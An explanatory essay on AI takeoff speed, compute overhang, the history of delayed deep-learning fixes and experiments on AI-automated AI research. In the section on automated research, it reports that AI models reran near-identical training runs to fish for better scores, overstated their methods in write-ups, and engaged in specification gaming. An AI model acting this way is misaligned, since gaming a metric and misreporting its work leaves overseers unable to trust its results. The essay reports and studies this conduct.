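Byrnes thinks the largest overhang lies outside language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human cortex is a mostly uniform structure of about 100 million repeating units, and that the instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the genome. People learned farming, science and rocketry with the same brain design. He takes this as proof that a fairly simple, very general learning algorithm exists, and guesses that a single consumer gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level version of it.

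Byrnes estimates that a brain-like system would need over 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022, which implies an enormous overhang. One of the largest models of that year used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the brain-like system would need at most 2.5 × 10²¹. A data centre that can perform 10²⁶ operations in one training run would have at least 40,000 times as much compute as needed, equal to nearly eight years of fourfold annual growth. Byrnes expects the new method to benefit from that surplus, because developers could add more simulated neurons, run them faster, and copy a trained system as often as they liked.

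He also argues that low training costs make a sudden change more likely. Developers would not need to sell early versions to pay for larger ones, so the public might see little before superintelligence arrived. A system could go from unimpressive to superhuman in a single training run, which might take a couple of weeks. This could happen without AI systems improving themselves, though he thinks self-improvement could shorten the process further.

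In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses the history of language models to support this forecast. He contrasts two views of machine learning. In the first, researchers using a given approach quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. In the second, they spend thousands of person-years finding a long series of improvements that together multiply efficiency many times over.

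The first view implies sudden progress when a new approach arrives, although it sounds like an argument for smooth progress and Byrnes loosely associates it with Christiano. Suppose the first working version of a brain-like system is 1,000 times less efficient than it could be. If research improves efficiency by 30 percent a year, closing the gap takes about 26 years. If researchers usually get near the ceiling almost immediately, closing it takes very little time. Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms for language models improved less than tenfold after the transformer, so he expects a more sudden takeoff.

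He calls this weak evidence, but says two differences strengthen his case. A brain-like system would not rely on large collections of human text, so it would not need the long effort to improve training data. It would also be cheap to train, so researchers could test ideas much faster. The mistake in Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data went uncorrected for two years, partly because finding it required many expensive training runs.

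The history of image recognition fits his argument less well. After AlexNet, the compute needed to match its accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, so researchers had not been close to the limit of efficiency when the approach first worked. Progress could also be slow even when experiments were quick to run. The networks of the 2000s often trained in hours or days, yet researchers still needed years to find better starting weights.

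### Objections from Greenblatt and others

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in 2025 that even a simple algorithm can take a long time to develop. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but developing it took many years of research. He expects early versions of a brain-like method to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Laboratories would run them on their largest clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, laboratories would have used a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research.

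On this view, a compute overhang makes the first useful system arrive earlier and in a cruder form. In the calculation above, a data centre with 40,000 times the required compute could run even a version that wasted 99.9 percent of it. People would see the method working while it still needed a lot of improvement. Byrnes's answer holds only if the crude version lacks some essential part and is therefore useless however much compute it gets.

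Greenblatt also expects developers to combine a new method with language models, which would give it useful abilities sooner and connect it to the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, because he thinks a habit of automatic repetition would get in the way of understanding. He argues that a person who hears a confusing remark asks what it means, whereas a language model trained on the remark becomes more likely to repeat it. Greenblatt replies that language models learn more than repetition from imitation, since training on random computer code improves their work in many other settings.

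They also disagree about what board games show. Byrnes argues that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took much more work than getting it far beyond that level. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, went from roughly the strength of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, while the total compute used less than tripled. Greenblatt cautions that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, because the final version used a larger network and trained for longer. He estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If hardware grew fourfold a year, that increase would take two and a half to four years, but a laboratory with a large enough overhang could cover it at once.

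Another commenter pointed out that evolution finds brain designs through small changes, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains 20 separate innovations, researchers who had found some of them should already have a moderately capable system. One reply was that engineers who copy a finished machine don't build its parts in the order they were invented. Steam engines developed through many crude but working versions, yet someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece was in place. Byrnes replied that partial versions would still do nothing that language models can't.

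In 2025 Greenblatt estimated a 10 percent chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or about 400 times more effective compute, before AI systems can fully automate AI research. His estimate was 20 percent for such an advance at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence. He gave about a 3 percent chance to the scenario closest to Byrnes's, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He thought the huge investments in AI were modest evidence against that scenario, because people would expect such investments if progress were gradual, but not if a breakthrough came from obscurity.

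## How long do simple fixes stay undiscovered?

Researchers published early versions of five of the main fixes 12 to 41 years before the fixes came into general use. Much of the long wait for trainable deep networks therefore came after the ideas existed but before many people used them. Some of these ideas could have helped straight away, while others offered little until networks and datasets had grown. A faster search for ideas, perhaps by AI systems, could bring large gains on existing computers if useful ideas are sitting unused today, but it would achieve less if ideas become useful only as compute grows.

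### When the ideas appeared

In the If Anyone Builds It essay, Yudkowsky and Soares write that researchers began scaling initial weights six decades after 1943, which would be about 2003. But Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues had already published the rule in *Efficient Backprop* (1998), following a 1996 workshop talk. They recommended a standard deviation of 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, which is equivalent to the variance of 1/n that Glorot and Bengio's 2010 formula gives for layers of equal width. Bottou had scaled weights by 1/√n in a speech recognizer as early as 1988, but did not compare the rule with any other. Schraudolph and Sejnowski trace a related trick, setting each unit's learning rate by its number of inputs, to a paper from 1986, the year backpropagation became popular.

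Yudkowsky and Soares also write that, to their knowledge, the idea of taking larger steps when tiny gradients keep pointing the same way first appeared in 2012. But Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun published a method that does this, Rprop, in 1993. Rprop ignores the size of the gradient and gives each weight its own step size, which grows by 20 percent each time the gradient keeps its sign and halves when the sign flips. After 20 increases in a row, the step is about 38 times as large.

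Hinton's RMSprop (2012) adapted this idea to large datasets, where each step uses only a small batch of examples. In his course, he described a weight whose gradient is 0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The ten gradients cancel out, so the weight should stay roughly where it is, but Rprop would move it nine times in one direction and once in the other. RMSprop divides all ten gradients by a similar number, so they still cancel.

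| Fix | Early version | General use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1969, a vision network by Kunihiko Fukushima | about 2010 | 41 years |
| Larger steps for persistent gradients | 1993, Rprop | 2012, RMSprop | 19 years |
| Paths that add old values to new ones | 1997, long short-term memory | 2015, residual networks | 18 years |
| Layer-wise pretraining without labels | 1991, Schmidhuber's stacked recurrent networks | 2006, Hinton's digit network | 15 years |
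| Initial weights scaled by number of inputs | 1998, *Efficient Backprop* | 2010, Glorot and Bengio's rule | 12 years |

The longest delay, for ReLU, is long partly because it is counted from Fukushima's 1969 network. He designed that network's connections by hand, so vanishing gradients were not a problem for him. Researchers had little reason to study how activation functions affect gradients until backpropagation spread in 1986, and counted from then, the delay is 24 years. The early versions also differed from the later ones. Schmidhuber's networks processed sequences, and each one learned to predict its next input and passed on only what it had failed to predict. Adapting this to images took further work.

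The five delays average 21 years, but this is a poor guide to how long the next fix will take. The table contains only ideas that people eventually took up, so it leaves out any that are still unused, however old. It also leaves out fixes that spread quickly, such as batch normalization, which most deep learning models used within about three years. Even batch normalization had a forerunner in at least one university course of the late 1990s, which taught that the argument for normalizing a network's inputs also applies to its hidden units, but that this was hard to do because the weights keep changing during training.

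### Ideas that were ready to use

The best evidence that a usable idea went unused comes from an online discussion in December 2014. Sixteen years after LeCun's group had published its rule for setting initial weights, leading image networks were still being trained without it. Chintala (2014) reported retraining AlexNet with initial weights based on the 1998 paper. The network reached its usual error in 50 passes through the data instead of 90, and Chintala could also remove the layers that rescaled each unit by its neighbours without increasing the error. Other large image networks trained faster too.

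The code did not apply the rule correctly. Sander Dieleman pointed out in a reply to Chintala that it drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, whereas the paper had recommended 1/√n as the standard deviation. The weights' standard deviation was therefore too small by a factor of √3. This uniform range was the usual rule of the 2000s, which Glorot and Bengio had criticized four years earlier. Chintala answered that the mistake was known and that people had kept it because it worked slightly better in practice.

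Good advice was also hard to find, even when it had been published. Another participant, Eric Battenberg, had asked about initial weights a couple of months before and regretted that nobody had mentioned a recent paper by Andrew Saxe and colleagues that dealt with the problem.

But cutting 90 passes to 50 is only a 1.8-fold saving. At the rate of hardware progress that Cireşan and colleagues estimated, faster computers would have given the same saving in about a year. Neglecting the rule was wasteful, but AlexNet had already won its contest without it.

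### Ideas that had to wait for scale

The same discussion contains evidence for the opposite explanation. Dieleman recommended multiplying the spread of the weights by √2 in ReLU layers, and Saxe gave the same factor. This doubles the variance, which is the correction that Kaiming He's team derived in a paper two months later. Dieleman expected such corrections to matter more now that the best image networks had 20 or more layers. So several people had found this fix by about the time networks became deep enough to need it.

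In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes similarly suggests that the mistake in Kaplan's 2020 rule made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers then found it fairly soon. The Chinchilla work corrected the mistake in 2022. The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues used fit this explanation, since they make the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules about equal at 10¹⁹ operations.

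The better rule was found fairly soon, but the delay still allowed a good deal of waste. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and at 10²³ the better rule already reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 7. A two-year delay could leave a sevenfold gain unused on the largest models, even in a fast-growing field with many well-funded laboratories.

Not every fix would have helped much if it had been found earlier. Better initial weights would probably have helped in the 1990s, because they improve even fairly shallow networks. Residual connections would have done little for the image networks of 1997, which had fewer than ten layers. The evidence on ReLU is mixed, since it helped Nair and Hinton's shallow networks but not Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader.

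When a method's advantage grows with scale, growing compute makes the method easier to find. Forethought points out that a new idea has to beat a well-tuned older method before anyone notices it, which is easier when the advantage is larger. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one, so researchers could hardly miss it.

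The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that if compute rises fourfold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by roughly 47 percent a year. At that rate, a 1.5-fold gain that researchers might mistake for luck becomes a sixfold gain in three and a half years. Forethought concludes that governments could not easily hold back algorithms whose advantage grows with compute while letting compute itself grow. Its example is a proposal called AI 2040, which would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² operations by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

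### Waiting for the next paradigm

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander uses the intervals between past advances to estimate the wait for a new paradigm, a larger change than a simple fix. He is replying to people who think human-level AI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. The landmarks he lists on the way to today's language models are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

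He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If a years have passed since the last landmark of some kind, the chance of waiting more than x further years for the next is

a / (a + x)

There is a one-in-two chance that the next landmark arrives before x = a, and a one-in-four chance that it arrives before x = a/3. The transformer is nine years old, so this gives a median wait of nine years for an equally important advance and a 25 percent chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance of one within about five. Alexander notes that three to five years is about as long as many people expect language models alone to take.

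This rule is hard to test on the history it comes from. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given deep learning about a 2 percent chance of arriving within a year. In 1977, it would have given a median wait of ten years, but the actual wait was 33. Neither result refutes the rule, because it spreads its predictions so widely that almost no outcome could. The rule also depends on the choice of landmarks. Someone who counted step-by-step reasoning as a new paradigm would get a median wait of two years.

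Alexander treats his figures as upper limits on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems are starting to add to their work. He also expects that if language models stopped improving, laboratories would spend a few months trying existing proposals until one worked. The fixes give some support to his assumption that suitable proposals would already exist, since most of them appeared in print long before people needed them. They give less support to a delay of only a few months, because known ideas often failed until someone got the details right. For example, Rprop failed with small batches, and momentum failed with badly chosen initial weights.

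### Can AI systems shorten the delay?

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could match a recent human discovery. In this training method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye gave two models that had never seen the method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics-card time each and a strong existing baseline to improve on. The models had no internet access and had to think of ideas, implement them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

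GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was only 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model had access to. Fable 5 reached 2 percent, which is practically no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance produce a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups presented the methods as newer and more useful than they were, so people had to check everything.

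Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during their own training, but neither fully matched its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and implementing them are bottlenecks. The history of the fixes supports this, since a sound idea can fail in its first trials because something else in the system is wrong. The SDPO comparison is an early result from a single task, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

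AI systems do better when the goal is to improve a number that a quick experiment can measure. In one popular contest, entrants try to train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, as fast as possible. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Fable introduced new ideas into the best existing program. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments. In all their runs, they saved time mainly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

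The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a similar task, measured by how many training steps a 124-million-parameter language model needed to reach a fixed loss. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, with no information about better methods except that one existed. The latest record claim was 2,600 steps. The most effective improvements were changes to the optimizer, such as upper and lower limits on the size of the weights and of each step. These closely resemble the old fixes, so automated search can find this kind of idea when it improves the result of a test that takes little compute.

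*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes an experiment by the evaluation group METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, but the returns fell much more slowly as spending on them rose.

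In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems proved conjectures in 2026 that had been open for decades. A program can check a formal proof line by line with little compute, so a system can try a huge number of approaches and keep only the correct ones. There is no equivalent check for a training method. Testing one takes a training run, the result depends partly on luck, and the comparison is fair only if someone has tuned the older method equally well.

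Scale-dependent methods make the testing problem worse. Suppose an AI system divides 10²¹ operations equally among 100 trial runs. At 10¹⁹ operations per run, Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule lead to almost the same loss, so the system would discard a factor-of-7 improvement at 10²³ operations. To find it, the system would have to compare results at several scales and extrapolate correctly. The changes that contributed most to past progress are therefore among the hardest to find with an automated search that relies on small trial runs.

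### Acceleration on a fixed stock of computers

If AI systems could eventually do all AI research, each improvement they made might help them make the next one faster, even with no new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same computers can run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers. If the second takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this second pattern continued, progress would become unlimited within eight months, though physical limits would stop it first.

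Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. For image recognition, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

That estimate comes from years when compute was growing quickly, which helps scale-dependent methods. In later notes, Forethought calculates from the first version of Gundlach's figures that the efficiency of language models doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. If the same correction applied to r, r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.75. Each doubling would then take 25 percent longer than the last, instead of 18 percent less time. The two estimates concern different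 fields, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that scale-dependence could turn an expected acceleration into a slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. Economists usually assume that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, so that better algorithms always help. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 has no effect on C without more compute. If AI progress worked this way, even a million brilliant AI researchers would soon run out of useful things to discover without new chips.

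However, past progress may make algorithms look more dependent on scale than they have to be. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were scaling up. Laboratories whose compute doubled every few months had little reason to look for ways to get more from small training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems would start looking for them, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent. The slower rate of progress at fixed compute would then underestimate what a determined search could find.

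Some evidence suggests that small models still had a lot of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithms with cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by half about every nine months. But Byrnes breaks down a similar 600-fold fall in cost and finds that hardware and better data could account for most of it, so the search for better small-scale methods may have contributed much less.

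Forethought adds another reason for uncertainty. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using, the number available at past levels is weak evidence of the number at future ones. An automated search that began with training runs of 10³² operations might have far more algorithms to find than one that began at 10²⁷. Scale-dependence could therefore make a software-driven acceleration either more or less likely.

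Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI development is to accelerating by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research, how much research increases with capability, and how much capability increases with better algorithms. Development accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1. They put the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

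Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that using a more recent model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The researchers think even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

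The threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the benefits of those improvements do not depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's finding that small-scale progress was closer to 1.5-fold a year. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 40 percent per point instead of 15, which would leave present systems much further from it. But each new model also seems to contribute more to research than the last, so an average over the past two years may understate what the next few points on the index will add.
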